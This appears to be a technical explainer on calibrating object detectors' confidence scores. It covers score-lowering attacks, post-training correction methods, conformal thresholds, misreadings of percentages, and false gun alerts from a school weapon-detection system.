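Emde and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on the calibration error that any change up to a given size could cause in classifiers that average their answers over many noisy copies of an image. They then trained networks on calibration attacks to lower this bound. On CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, it fell from 56.4 to 47.1 points for the largest changes they compared, but only from 10.9 to 10.0 for the smallest. On ImageNet, it fell by 1 to 2 points.

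A more recent method, from Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, works on an already trained classifier. For each group of predictions with similar confidence, it adds up three terms:

ceiling = measured calibration error + allowance for chance + (sensitivity of the confidence × size of the change)

With two sizes of transformer, the ceiling on a group's error held for 90% to 99% of the groups on medical images like those used to fit it. But it was typically 0.3 to 0.5 away from the true error, so a group with an error of 0.1 might have a ceiling of 0.5. It held less often on images from a different distribution. The sensitivity is an approximation, so the ceiling isn't guaranteed to hold. Fillioux and colleagues call the work a first step.

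### How a lower score becomes a missed object

All the experiments so far in this section used classifiers, which return a label however low the confidence is, whereas a detector discards boxes with low scores. If an attack lowers a person's score from 0.62 to 0.45 and the operating threshold is 0.5, the box and its label disappear, even though "person" may still be the highest class score for that candidate. In a detector without a background class, the threshold determines whether the output is "person" or nothing, so a change in confidence alone can change the decision.

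Hiding an object by lowering its confidence can take a smaller change than relabelling it. Suppose a detector with sigmoid scores and a threshold of 0.5 gives a box 0.62 for person and 0.10 for dog. Lowering the person score to the threshold requires a change of 0.49 in its raw output, while raising the dog score until it overtakes the person score requires a change of 2.7. Objects just above the threshold are the easiest to hide, since a score of 0.95 would need a change of 2.9 to reach 0.5.

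The usual tests might not catch this failure either, because D-ECE doesn't count missed objects and average precision can stay the same when all the scores fall together. Measuring recall at the operating threshold would reveal the loss.

Studies of object-hiding attacks support this mechanism. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, explain that a well-placed box still exists after its score falls below the threshold, but the detector doesn't output it. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) also counts an object as missed when its score falls below the threshold, both for a camera detector and for one that combines a camera with a laser scanner.

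The threshold can greatly affect an attack's measured success rate. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested attacks on single-person images and evaluated each detector's output at several thresholds. Against the small version of YOLO26, the success rate was 41% at a threshold of 0.1, 57% at 0.25 and 65% at 0.5. Against the smallest version of Grounding DINO, it was 5% at 0.1 and 81% at 0.4. Many of the people "hidden" from Grounding DINO at 0.4 probably still had a box with a score between 0.1 and 0.4. In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024), YOLOv8 detected nothing in one altered image at a threshold of 0.50 but produced inaccurate detections at 0.25.

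Losing one box doesn't always hide the object, because non-maximum suppression may then keep a looser box on the same person that it would otherwise have deleted. Cao and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if no remaining box touches the pedestrian. They designed their patch to reduce both the scores and the fit of the boxes, because lowering the scores alone often leaves a looser box behind.

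Few experiments have directly tested attacks that change only a detector's confidence scores, and none published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have kept the boxes and labels fixed while doing so. The closest is *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026), which searches for small image changes that lower the confidence of correctly labelled detections but also make their boxes fit worse. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) simulate attacks that erase laser-scanner readings to hide vehicles. They also examine how far the scores fall, as a side effect, for the vehicles that the detectors still find.

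It is also unclear which defences would carry over. Compression scaling looks unsuitable because it assumes that most low-scoring answers are right. Most of a detector's low-scoring candidates are background, so raising their scores to recover one hidden person could also produce many false detections.

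## Correcting scores after training and setting thresholds

Developers can remove much of the gap between a detector's scores and its hit rate without changing the network. In post-hoc calibration, they run the trained detector on labelled images, compare its scores with how often its detections are correct, and fit a curve that converts each raw score into a corrected one. The software then applies that curve to every new detection.

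The labelled images used to fit a correction have to be new to the detector, because it is right more often on images it trained on than it will be in use. Gilg and colleagues fitted some of their box-size corrections on training images, and they warn against treating the resulting scores as well calibrated.

### Three ways to fit the curve

In the worked example from the section on calibration, 60 of the 100 detections scored 0.90, and 75% of those were correct. The other 40 scored 0.50, and 60% of those were correct. The calibration error (D-ECE) was 0.13. An ideal correction would change 0.90 to 0.75 and 0.50 to 0.60.

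Temperature scaling divides the network's raw output z by a single number T, the temperature, before the usual formula turns it into a score. For a sigmoid detector,

corrected score = sigmoid(z / T)

A softmax detector divides all its raw outputs by the same T. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes choosing T to minimise the negative log likelihood on the labelled images, the same cross-entropy penalty that training uses. A T above 1 makes the scores less extreme.

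A score of 0.90 corresponds to a raw output of 2.20. Dividing by T = 2 gives 1.10, which corresponds to a corrected score of 0.75, the correct value. But a score of 0.50 corresponds to a raw output of 0, which stays at 0 whatever T is. Temperature scaling therefore fixes the 60 overconfident detections but leaves the 40 underconfident ones unchanged, and D-ECE falls to 0.04.

Platt scaling adds a shift:

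corrected score = sigmoid(a × z + b)

The developer fits a and b by minimising the same penalty. In the example, the best values are a = 0.315 and b = 0.405. The raw output of 2.20 becomes 1.10, which gives a score of 0.75, and the raw output of 0 becomes 0.405, which gives a score of 0.60. D-ECE falls to zero on these detections. The same curve would turn a score of 0.20 into 0.49, but that is a guess because the example had no detections with scores near 0.20.

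Isotonic regression doesn't assume a formula. It finds the curve with the smallest squared error among all curves that never fall as the score rises. With five detections, the calculation goes like this:

1. Sort the detections by score, and write 1 for each correct one and 0 for each false one.
2. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, replace both with their average.
3. Repeat, averaging whole groups if necessary, until the values never fall.

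| Raw score | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | no (0) | yes (1) | no (0) | yes (1) | yes (1) |
| Corrected score | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The curve can take almost any rising shape, so it can fix errors that Platt scaling can't, but it needs far more data. In this example, it assigns a score of 100% based on only two detections and maps scores of 0.5 and 0.6 to the same value.

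*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared post-training correction methods on image and text classifiers and found that temperature scaling, the simplest, was often the best. That result made temperature scaling the usual choice for detectors too, although it is a poor choice for them.

### Fitting a curve to a detector

A detector produces many low-scoring boxes that the user never sees, and these can dominate the fit of the correction curve. Kuzucu and colleagues therefore use two thresholds for each class. They discard detections below the first, fit the curve to the rest, and apply the second to the corrected scores to get the final list. They choose both thresholds by minimising LRP, an error measure that combines false detections, missed objects and inaccurate boxes.

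The second threshold is necessary because correcting the scores changes which detections an old threshold keeps. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.80 keeps 60 detections before Platt scaling and none afterwards.

Kuzucu and colleagues tested the methods on Deformable DETR, using LaECE0, the average gap between the scores and the fit of the boxes:

| Correction | COCO | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
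| none | 12.7 | 20.3 |
| one temperature for all classes | 12.5 | 20.9 |
| a temperature for each class, low scores left out | 10.6 | 12.7 |
| Platt scaling, same set-up | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| isotonic regression, same set-up | 7.7 | 9.0 |

A single temperature barely helped. Most of the improvement on Cityscapes came from correcting each class separately and leaving out low scores. The shift term in Platt scaling helped further on both datasets.

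Isotonic regression also worked on every other detector tested. Across 14 detectors, it reduced calibration errors from between 10.6 and 34.4 points to between 6.7 and 8.9. Faster R-CNN's error fell from 27.0 to 8.6. Since detectors with very different calibration became nearly equal, a buyer comparing detectors probably shouldn't give much weight to the calibration of their raw scores.

Penquitt and colleagues found a similar ranking with six detectors on four datasets. They fitted one curve per dataset to predict whether a detection was correct at an IoU of 0.5, and isotonic regression beat Platt scaling in all 24 combinations. On COCO, YOLOv8-L's error fell from 0.098 to 0.008 with Platt scaling and to 0.0017 with isotonic regression. Some of their corrected errors are too small to take literally. The lowest is 0.0000006, but chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.0001 in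 a million new detections of which 2% were correct. They fitted and tested the curves by cross-validation on the same images, which can make errors cancel when the results are pooled. They also used the original labels, which they showed to be incomplete, so some detections of real objects were counted as false when the curves were fitted.

### Calibration during training

Other researchers change the training itself. *Cal-DETR* (Munir, Khan and colleagues, 2023) argues that correcting scores after training requires a held-out set of labelled images, which many real projects don't have, and that the right temperature depends on the network and the data.

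Cal-DETR makes two changes to detection transformers. The last part of such a network is a stack of layers, each of which produces its own estimate of every class's raw output. Cal-DETR measures how much those estimates vary and shrinks the final one accordingly:

adjusted output = z × (1 − tanh(variance))

The tanh function maps the variance to the range from 0 to 1. If z is 2 and the variance is 0.5, the adjusted output is 1.08, and the score falls from 88% to 75%. Negative outputs also move towards zero, so the same variance raises a score of 12% to 25%. Disagreement between layers therefore moves scores towards 50% from either direction.

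The other change blends each object's raw outputs with the average over all the objects in the image and softens the labels to match, so training rewards extreme scores less. With a blending weight of 0.9 and three objects of different classes, an object's target would be 0.9 for its own class and 0.05 for each of the other two.

A more direct approach adds a penalty for miscalibration to the ordinary training loss. In the version that Zhang and Su study, this penalty is the average of |score − correctness|. If 70% of a group of similar boxes are correct, and correctness is either 0 or 1, the average penalty for a score p is 0.7 × (1 − p) + 0.3 × p, which is lowest at p = 1. The penalty would therefore push the whole group's scores to 100% if the ordinary loss didn't counteract it.

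The definition of a correct detection also affects calibration. On infrared drone images of tiny people, Zhang and Su found that a penalty based on IoU made calibration worse than no penalty. In the images where people stood out least from the background, the calibration error rose from 0.069 to 0.076 because the penalty lowered the scores of boxes that were only a pixel or two off. Their distance-based definition gave a lower error than the IoU penalty, both on their own distance-based measure and in a separate check of how far the boxes' centres were from the real ones. Applying isotonic regression afterwards lowered the error further, so a project can use both.

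### Correction after training against correction during it

Kuzucu and colleagues compared the two approaches on Deformable DETR and COCO, using detections that scored above 0.30 for D-ECE.

| Method | D-ECE | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| no correction | 12.8 | 44.1 |
| Cal-DETR | 8.7 | 44.4 |
| isotonic regression, fitted on COCO images | 1.3 | 44.1 |
| isotonic regression, fitted on Objects365 images | 14.2 | 44.1 |

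Isotonic regression removed about 90% of the error, and Cal-DETR about a third. Four other training-time methods had errors between 9.8 and 15.6. Isotonic regression left average precision at 44.1 because average precision depends only on the order of the detections, and adjusting the scores with a rising curve barely changes that order.

The last row shows why earlier studies favoured training-time methods. Those studies, including the one on Cal-DETR, compared their methods with temperature scaling fitted on a different image collection from the one used for testing. A correction fitted on Objects365 left COCO scores slightly worse than no correction did. When the fitting and test images match properly, temperature scaling easily outperforms the training-time methods, despite needing less compute.

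The gains from training-time methods may also come from making up for a detector's poor training. On Cityscapes, Cal-DETR beat Deformable DETR (8.4 against 13.8, where lower is better) only under the short training schedule described earlier. With the longer schedule, Deformable DETR did better, at 2.9 against 4.0.

Munir and colleagues' practical objection still applies to projects with no labelled images to spare, but those projects also can't check whether Cal-DETR's scores are right.

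### One meaning at a time

A corrected score matches whatever target the developer fitted it to. Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression once to precision, the target in D-ECE, and once to precision multiplied by the fit of the correct boxes, the target in LaECE:

| Scores | D-ECE | LaECE |
|---|---|---|
| uncorrected | 12.8 | 13.2 |
| fitted to precision | 1.3 | 15.7 |
| fitted to precision × fit | 10.2 | 8.9 |

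Fitting to precision nearly eliminated D-ECE but made LaECE worse than before, because the two metrics have different targets. In the worked example, the target for detections scored around 0.90 was 0.75 under D-ECE and 0.60 under LaECE, so a single corrected score can't match both.

A developer who needs both the probability that a detection is correct and its expected IoU could fit two curves and output two numbers, for example "75% likely to be correct, expected IoU 0.8". If the software shows only one percentage, its documentation should state which of the two the percentage represents and the IoU threshold used.

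### Corrected scores on unfamiliar images

The curves come from one set of images, so they may not suit another. Kuzucu and colleagues fitted them on ordinary COCO and Cityscapes images and then measured LaECE0 on shifted ones:

| Test images | No correction | Cal-DETR | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 12.7 | 11.6 | 7.7 |
| Corrupted COCO | 14.6 | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| Obj45K | 16.4 | 18.8 | 17.2 |
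| Cityscapes | 20.3 | 21.3 | 9.0 |
| Corrupted Cityscapes | 21.4 | 23.0 | 16.4 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 18.5 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

The correction kept much of its value when blur, noise or fog was added to the same kind of scene. On Obj45K, a set of photographs from another collection, Objects365, it raised the average error slightly, from 16.4 to 17.2. The typical gap between a single box's score and its IoU still fell a little, from 35.8 to 33.3. So a curve from either collection doesn't suit the other.

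Cal-DETR did worse than no correction on Obj45K and on all three Cityscapes sets. The Cal-DETR paper had reported better calibration on unfamiliar images, but these results don't support building the method into a detector to protect calibration under distribution shift.

Correcting the scores also doesn't recover objects the detector missed. In fog, isotonic regression nearly halved the calibration error but left the detection error almost unchanged (69.4 before and 69.5 after).

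One possible remedy is to fit the curve on a wider mixture of images. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), the corrections that worked best under shift were fitted partly on images containing none of the classifier's classes. These images helped whether or not they resembled the real task. The approach is promising for detectors, but the gain may be smaller because a classifier must assign a class to every image, whereas a detector already processes plenty of background.

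### What a curve can't add

A rising correction curve can't separate detections with equal scores or reverse the order of any two detections in the same class. Suppose a detector labels two boxes "person 90%", one on a pedestrian and one on a coat rack. A curve that maps 0.90 to 0.75 relabels both "person 75%". The new figure better matches how often boxes scored 0.90 are correct, but it doesn't help the user tell which box is wrong.

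Separating them requires information that the score doesn't contain. Küppers and colleagues used the position and size of the box. Taylor and colleagues' model estimates the chance that each detection is real from 68 features, including its rank in the image, its overlap with stronger boxes, the margin between its top two classes and a summary of the network's internal features.

Agreement among several detectors is another kind of evidence. Campi and colleagues averaged the scores across models, counting a model that reported nothing as 0. If three out of five models report an object at 0.90, the combined score is 0.54. Some methods instead keep the highest score, which would be 0.90 even if only one model had found the object.

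Correcting scores can't recover an object the detector missed, because a missed object has no score. For the same reason, detectors don't give the probability that an area is empty. Riedlinger and colleagues tried to derive this probability from the scores of Faster R-CNN and CenterNet. For regions of one fixed size, Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 0.99 to 0.002. On regions of other sizes, the same correction was about as bad as no correction, because it was fitted to how often regions of the original size are empty.

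Separate curves for each class raise a different problem, because they can change which label scores highest. Suppose a box has raw scores of 0.64 for dog and 0.62 for person, and the curves change these to 0.45 and 0.52. Software that picks the label before correcting the scores reports "dog 45%", while software that corrects first reports "person 52%". Kuzucu and colleagues pick the label first, so the correction can't change it, but a dog box and a person box can still swap ranks.

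If both curves are accurate, the new label, "person", is the better answer. But curves fitted on few examples can make labels worse. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) found that, in networks that label every pixel, a correction fitted on a small held-out set could make the label map worse. Versions that keep the winning class, or the whole order of the classes, avoid this because they never change the label, and they still calibrate well. A developer who uses separate curves without such a constraint should measure accuracy again afterwards.

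### Choosing a threshold from costs

With calibrated scores, a threshold can follow directly from how bad each kind of error is. Taylor and colleagues let λ (lambda) be the number of false alarms a user would accept to avoid one miss. If a box has a chance p of being real, keeping it costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λ × p. Keeping it is the better choice when

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

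Someone who considers a missed pedestrian as bad as ten false alarms should keep every box with at least a 9.1% chance of containing a pedestrian. If a miss is only as bad as one false alarm (λ = 1), the threshold is 50%.

The rule depends on accurate probabilities. On ordinary driving images, Taylor and colleagues' probabilities were off by an average of only 0.11 percentage points. But in foggy photographs from another dataset, 17% of the detections given probabilities near 9.1% were correct. At λ = 10, the rule would therefore drop many boxes just below the threshold that were worth keeping.

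### Thresholds that limit the miss rate

A user may prefer to set a limit on misses directly. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that can do this without calibrated scores. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, applies it to cameras that raise one alarm per image. The procedure for a target miss rate α is:

1. Collect n labelled images that do contain fire or smoke.
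2. Give each image one score, such as the highest confidence score of any box in it.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Calculate k = α × (n + 1), rounded down, and use the k-th lowest score as the threshold.

With 199 images and a target of 5%, k is 10. A new fire image that resembles the others is equally likely to land in any of the 200 positions in the sorted list, so the chance that it falls below the tenth-lowest score is at most 10 in 200. This holds for any scores that put the images in some order. With fewer than 99 images, however, a target of 1% gives k = 0, and the system has to raise an alarm every time.

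Sandireddy tested two small public detectors on the 4,306 test images of D-Fire, a fire and smoke dataset. Sandireddy split the images in half at random 200 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other.

| Threshold | YOLOv8n: fires missed | YOLOv8n: false alarms | YOLOv5s: fires missed | YOLOv5s: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed at 0.50 | 17.3% | 0.7% | 8.4% | 0.9% |
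| fixed at 0.25 | 4.3% | 2.4% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| 10% target | 9.8% | 1.3% | 9.9% | 0.8% |
| 5% target | 4.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| 1% target | 0.9% | 9.2% | 0.9% | 6.9% |

"Fires missed" is the share of images with fire or smoke that triggered no alarm, and "false alarms" is the share of images without fire or smoke that triggered one. At a threshold of 0.50, one detector missed twice as many fires as the other. YOLOv8n needed a threshold of about 0.28 to reach the 5% target, and YOLOv5s needed about 0.42.

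The miss rates met their targets on average, as expected mathematically when both halves come from one shuffled dataset. Individual splits varied by about a percentage point. Lowering the miss rate from 5% to 1% multiplied false alarms by about four or five because some fire images were very hard to detect. In the worst misses shown for YOLOv8n, the model produced no box with a score of even 0.001, so no useful threshold can catch those fires.

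The rule that turns box scores into an image score also affects the false-alarm rate. One alternative combines the three highest box scores as 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)(1 − c₃), so three weak boxes at 0.30 give an image score of 0.66. At the 5% target, this rule cut false alarms to 1.9% and 1.2%. Ignoring very small boxes to remove noise raised false alarms to around 20% at the 1% target, because some real fires are tiny in the picture.

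The same procedure can limit false alarms instead. The developer would sort images without fire by score and set the threshold so that few of them exceed it. But there is only one threshold, so once it is set to limit one kind of error, the rate of the other depends on how well the detector separates images with fire from images without it.

### Limiting misses within an image

An image with ten pedestrians can be partly right, so a yes-or-no miss isn't always the best measure. Conformal risk control handles any loss between 0 and a maximum B that can only shrink as the detector keeps more boxes, such as the share of objects missed. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, apply it to detectors. For n calibration images, the condition is

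(sum of the losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The developer picks the strictest threshold that satisfies the condition. The condition includes B, the largest possible loss, to allow for the worst case on the next image. With 99 calibration images, a target of 20% and B = 1, the losses may add up to at most 19, so the average miss rate on those images must be about 19.2% or lower. The expected loss on a new image is then at most 20%.

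Taylor and colleagues used this rule in the weather tests described earlier. With a single threshold, the miss rate in fog exceeded the 20% limit in 98% of their random splits. With a separate threshold for each condition, the miss rate stayed between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image. Using separate thresholds requires information about the current weather, and the researchers' attempts to recognise fog from the camera alone failed.

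Andéol and colleagues also add a margin to each box to cover the object, and give each box a list of possible labels that should include the right one. These guarantees can hold and still be of little use. In one configuration for YOLOv8x, the lists averaged 68 of the 80 COCO classes.

When Taylor and colleagues repeated the experiment, they needed much smaller margins around the boxes than the published ones. They traced the difference to a probable software error that misplaces boxes when the program processes several images at once. In a small test, processing eight images at a time raised the average enlargement from 1.24 to 4.70, close to the published 4.54. If they are right, the original experiment met its target for box errors by enlarging misplaced boxes until they covered the objects. A conformal guarantee limits how often the output is wrong, but meeting it doesn't show that the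 detector works correctly.

### When the guarantee fails

All these guarantees assume that the new images are exchangeable with the calibration images, which roughly means that nobody could tell which set an image came from. A new camera, season or angle can break that assumption.

A change in the mix of images is enough to break the guarantee, even if each kind of image looks the same as before. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrates this by changing only how common each class is in the test set. The fire detectors have the same weakness. At the 5% target, YOLOv8n missed 0.4% of images with both fire and smoke but 8.2% of those with smoke alone. If a hillside camera sees mostly faint smoke, its real miss rate will be closer to 8% than 5%. Early smoke is also what a warning system most needs to catch. A separate threshold for smoke-only images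 would fix this but would also cause more false alarms.

In theory, if losses are between 0 and 1, a shift in conditions can push the expected loss above the target by at most the total variation distance between the old and new conditions. This distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. At a distance of 0.30, a 5% target guarantees only that the expected loss is at most 35%. Taylor and colleagues point out that the distance is unknown in practice, so an operator can't simply add it to the target.

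Recent methods try to adapt the threshold using unlabelled images from the new setting. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reweights the calibration examples so that, as a group, they better match the new data. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, use the classifier's guesses as labels and make them more random where the classifier is unsure. This reduced the loss of reliability on three sets of small images but made the lists of possible labels longer. Because the model supplies its own labels, the approach is weakest where the model is confidently wrong. Labelling a fresh sample from the new setting takes longer but is safer.

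An attack deliberately breaks the assumption. Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.42 misses 5% of people in ordinary clothes, and a patterned shirt lowers its wearer's score to 0.39. The detector will miss that person, and if everyone wore such a shirt, it could miss them all. The guarantee would still be mathematically true, because it never covered those images. Score correction offers no more protection, because a rising curve changes the scores but keeps their order, so a manipulated score stays below the scores it fell behind. Obadinma and colleagues also found that temperature scaling barely helped against attacks on a classifier's confidence. A developer could add photographs of patterned clothing to the calibration set, but the new threshold would cover only similar patterns, worn about as often as in that set, and an attacker can look for a pattern that isn't in it.

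## How people misread the percentage

IBM's *Confidence score*, a help page for the company's visual inspection software, says that with a score of 0.75 the model "has a confidence of 75% that the object is identified correctly." This definition is circular and doesn't state how often such detections are right, but a user could easily take it to mean a 75% chance that the detection is correct.

The page also suggests a minimum score of 0.9, so that the software inspects only objects detected with at least 90% confidence. At least nine in ten of the inspected objects can be expected to match their labels only if the scores are calibrated, though readers might take the threshold itself as a guarantee. The software also never inspects a real part that scores 0.85, so a high minimum is not necessarily the careful choice it might seem.

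Ultralytics' beginners' course lists "the model is 88% sure this is a bus" as a symptom of misreading the score, and advises users to pick a threshold from validation data instead of from the number's apparent meaning. The company's glossary is less strict. It first describes confidence as how likely a prediction is to be correct, and adds several paragraphs later that 0.9 is a usable probability only if the model is calibrated. Someone who reads just the opening will come away with the interpretation that the course warns against.

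### Common misreadings

People may mistake the score on one box for the accuracy of the whole system. Suppose a calibrated detector typically reports three boxes per image, with scores of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.55. Its precision is the average of those scores, 70%, but someone who looks only at the first box might call it 95% accurate.

The score can be read as the chance that a particular detection is right only if the scores are calibrated, and even then this reading leaves out what the viewer can see. If a box marked 90% is plainly around a mislabeled coat rack, the viewer has better information than the detector. The same is true of low scores, such as the 0.65 for the half-visible pedestrian in the street photograph, whom any viewer can recognize as a person. Ultralytics describes low scores on cut-off objects as normal.

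Scores from different models aren't comparable either. Suppose a control room runs two detectors. Of the boxes that detector A scores at 0.60, 80% are correct, while of those that detector B scores at 0.80, only 65% are. A guard who works through the alerts from the highest percentage down will check B's boxes first, even though A's are more likely to be correct. The match between score and correctness can also differ between classes within one model. For classes of unequal difficulty, Ultralytics recommends running the detector at the lowest threshold that any of them needs, then filtering each class at its own threshold.

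High scores can also make people think the detector found everything, but objects it missed have no scores. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a 16-year-old classmate. The school had a gun-detection system from the company Omnilert, and Matthews reports in *What is Omnilalert?* (2026) that an injured student has since sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. The lawsuit alleges that the system was running but didn't identify the handgun before the first shots, and that Omnilert didn't adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of a weapon limit detection. No court has ruled on these claims. If the system did miss the handgun, it gave no low score that could have warned staff before the shooting began.

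People also confuse a detector's confidence score with a confidence level in statistics. A 95% confidence level means that the method used to calculate an interval captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The score in "person 95%" involves no interval or repeated sampling.

A score for "gun" doesn't measure danger. A realistic toy pistol might score 0.97 because it looks like a pistol. The detector has no information about whether it can fire or what its owner intends.

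### When the object is rare

Even an alarm that performs well in tests can be wrong nearly every time in use, if the thing it looks for is rare. Take an alarm that catches 90% of real cases and goes off on 10% of the images without one. If r is the share of images that contain the object, then

chance that an alarm is right = 0.9 × r / (0.9 × r + 0.1 × (1 − r))

The table shows what happens with 100,000 images.

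| Images with the object | Real alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,000 | 9,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 9,900 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% |

The alarm distinguishes the two kinds of image equally well in every row. In the last row, so many images lack the object that false alarms on a tenth of them far outnumber the real ones. For half of the alarms in that row to be right, the alarm could go off on only about 0.09% of the images without the object. For 90% to be right, the limit would be about 0.01%, or one in 10,000 of those images.

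This also explains how a seller and a critic can give very different figures for the same product. In the last row, the alarm goes off on 10% of the images without the object, and 99.1% of the alarms are false. People may call either figure the "false positive rate", though statisticians use the term for the first.

A calibrated score has the same problem. Suppose a developer calibrates an image-level score on test images, half of which contain the object, so that 90% of the images scored 0.90 really do. In use, only one image in a thousand contains it, but otherwise the images look the same as before. The detector still outputs 0.90, because it computes the score from the pixels and not from how common the object is at the site. To correct the score, convert it to odds and multiply by the change in the odds of the object being present:

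corrected odds = score / (1 − score) × (new odds / old odds)

The old odds are 1 to 1, and the new odds are 1 to 999. A score of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, which become 9 to 999, or a 0.9% chance. A score of 0.99 becomes a 9% chance, and a score of 0.999 becomes a 50% chance.

A developer can avoid the problem by calibrating on images from the site, with the object as rare as it is in real use. But if one image in a thousand contains the object, the developer needs about 100,000 labelled images to get 100 that contain it. For guns in schools, nobody could gather such a set from real events.

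The usual remedy is to have a person check each alarm. If a reviewer approves 90% of the real alarms and 10% of the false ones, 81 real and 999 false alarms remain from the last row of the table, and 7.5% of them are right. That is about eight times the original 0.9%, but still low. The calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the detector's. If the reviewer approves everything marked "90%", the share of correct alarms stays at 0.9%.

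### The false gun alarm at Kenwood High School

On the evening of October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, while waiting with friends for a ride home from football practice. Omnilert's software, which searches the school's camera footage for guns, flagged him. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

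| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | the principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | the first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Allen told the television station WMAR that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*).

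People had reviewed the alert twice by 7:06. Matthews writes that Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at it first and forwarded it, and the school district's reviewers then rejected it. The system failed after that, when the principal didn't learn of the cancellation in time.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the alert. According to The Banner, it went to fifteen people, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and paused to enlarge the image. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation message. The principal noticed that message only after trying to reach the safety staff and speaking with the police. The investigators recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and that the district review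 how many people receive them.

The confidence figure is an allegation from the students' side. Allen and three other students sued Omnilert, the school district and the police in November 2026. In *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, says that the system reported to the school a 90% probability of a gun. The district's timeline doesn't include a score, and neither do the reports by The Banner and WMAR on the Inspector General's findings. It's also unclear whether the principal saw a percentage or took it into account.

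If there was a 90% score, the district's record with earlier alerts is a better guide to how to read it than the number itself. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. If both rates apply to the same stream of alerts, then out of 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required a call to the police.

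The lawsuit cites the investigation for its claim that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives. The investigation's finding is narrower, because some alerts that didn't need the police showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so they weren't necessarily mistakes by the software. The figures don't measure Omnilert's calibration, which would require the scores of the other alerts. They do show that a forwarded alert, on its own, was weak evidence of an emergency.

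That is unsurprising given how much footage the system searches. The district puts the number of cameras at more than 7,000. If each one supplied a single image per second for eight hours, the software would examine about 200 million images a day. Even one false alarm per million images would then produce around 200 a day. (The image rate is invented, and consecutive images from one camera are far from independent, so a real count would be different.)

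Someone who took the 90% literally would also misread a cancellation. Suppose reviewers cancel 5% of alerts that show a real gun and 99% of false alerts. If 90 out of every 100 alerts were real, reviewers would cancel 4.5 real ones and 9.9 false ones, so a cancelled alert would still have a 31% chance of being real. A principal who believed that would have good reason to call the police anyway. If only 1% of alerts are real, the chance after a cancellation is about 1 in 2,000. A score computed at 7:04 doesn't change when three people reject the alert at 7:06, so a display that still shows "90%" after the review is out of date.

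Investigators and the company also gave different causes for the alert. The Inspector General's report, as The Banner quotes it, attributes the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. A single percentage would not help decide between these explanations.

Allen's grandfather suspects that racial bias played a part. The Inspector General found no bias. The Banner notes that the software doesn't consider race or gender, but a detector can still have different error rates for different groups. For example, the contrast between a hand and a dark object depends on skin tone. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups would test for bias more directly.

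A Florida school had an alarm like Kenwood's. The OECD's *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School* (2025) records that a weapon detector at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo mistook a student's clarinet for a gun, and the school went into a "Code Red" lockdown. The entry is an AI-generated summary, so its details deserve less weight than those in the Baltimore County records.

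### How a displayed score changes people's decisions

Obadinma and colleagues summarise research on people who make decisions with help from AI. Zhang and colleagues (2020) and Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that people were more likely to rely on a model when it gave high confidence scores. Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) found that confident wrong answers led people to rely on the AI too much, and that a few such answers were enough to damage both users' trust and their performance.

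These findings concern AI advice in general, and a guard who can see the camera image may behave differently from someone who has only the AI's answer. They still suggest that errors in high scores do the most harm, because people tend to follow those scores.

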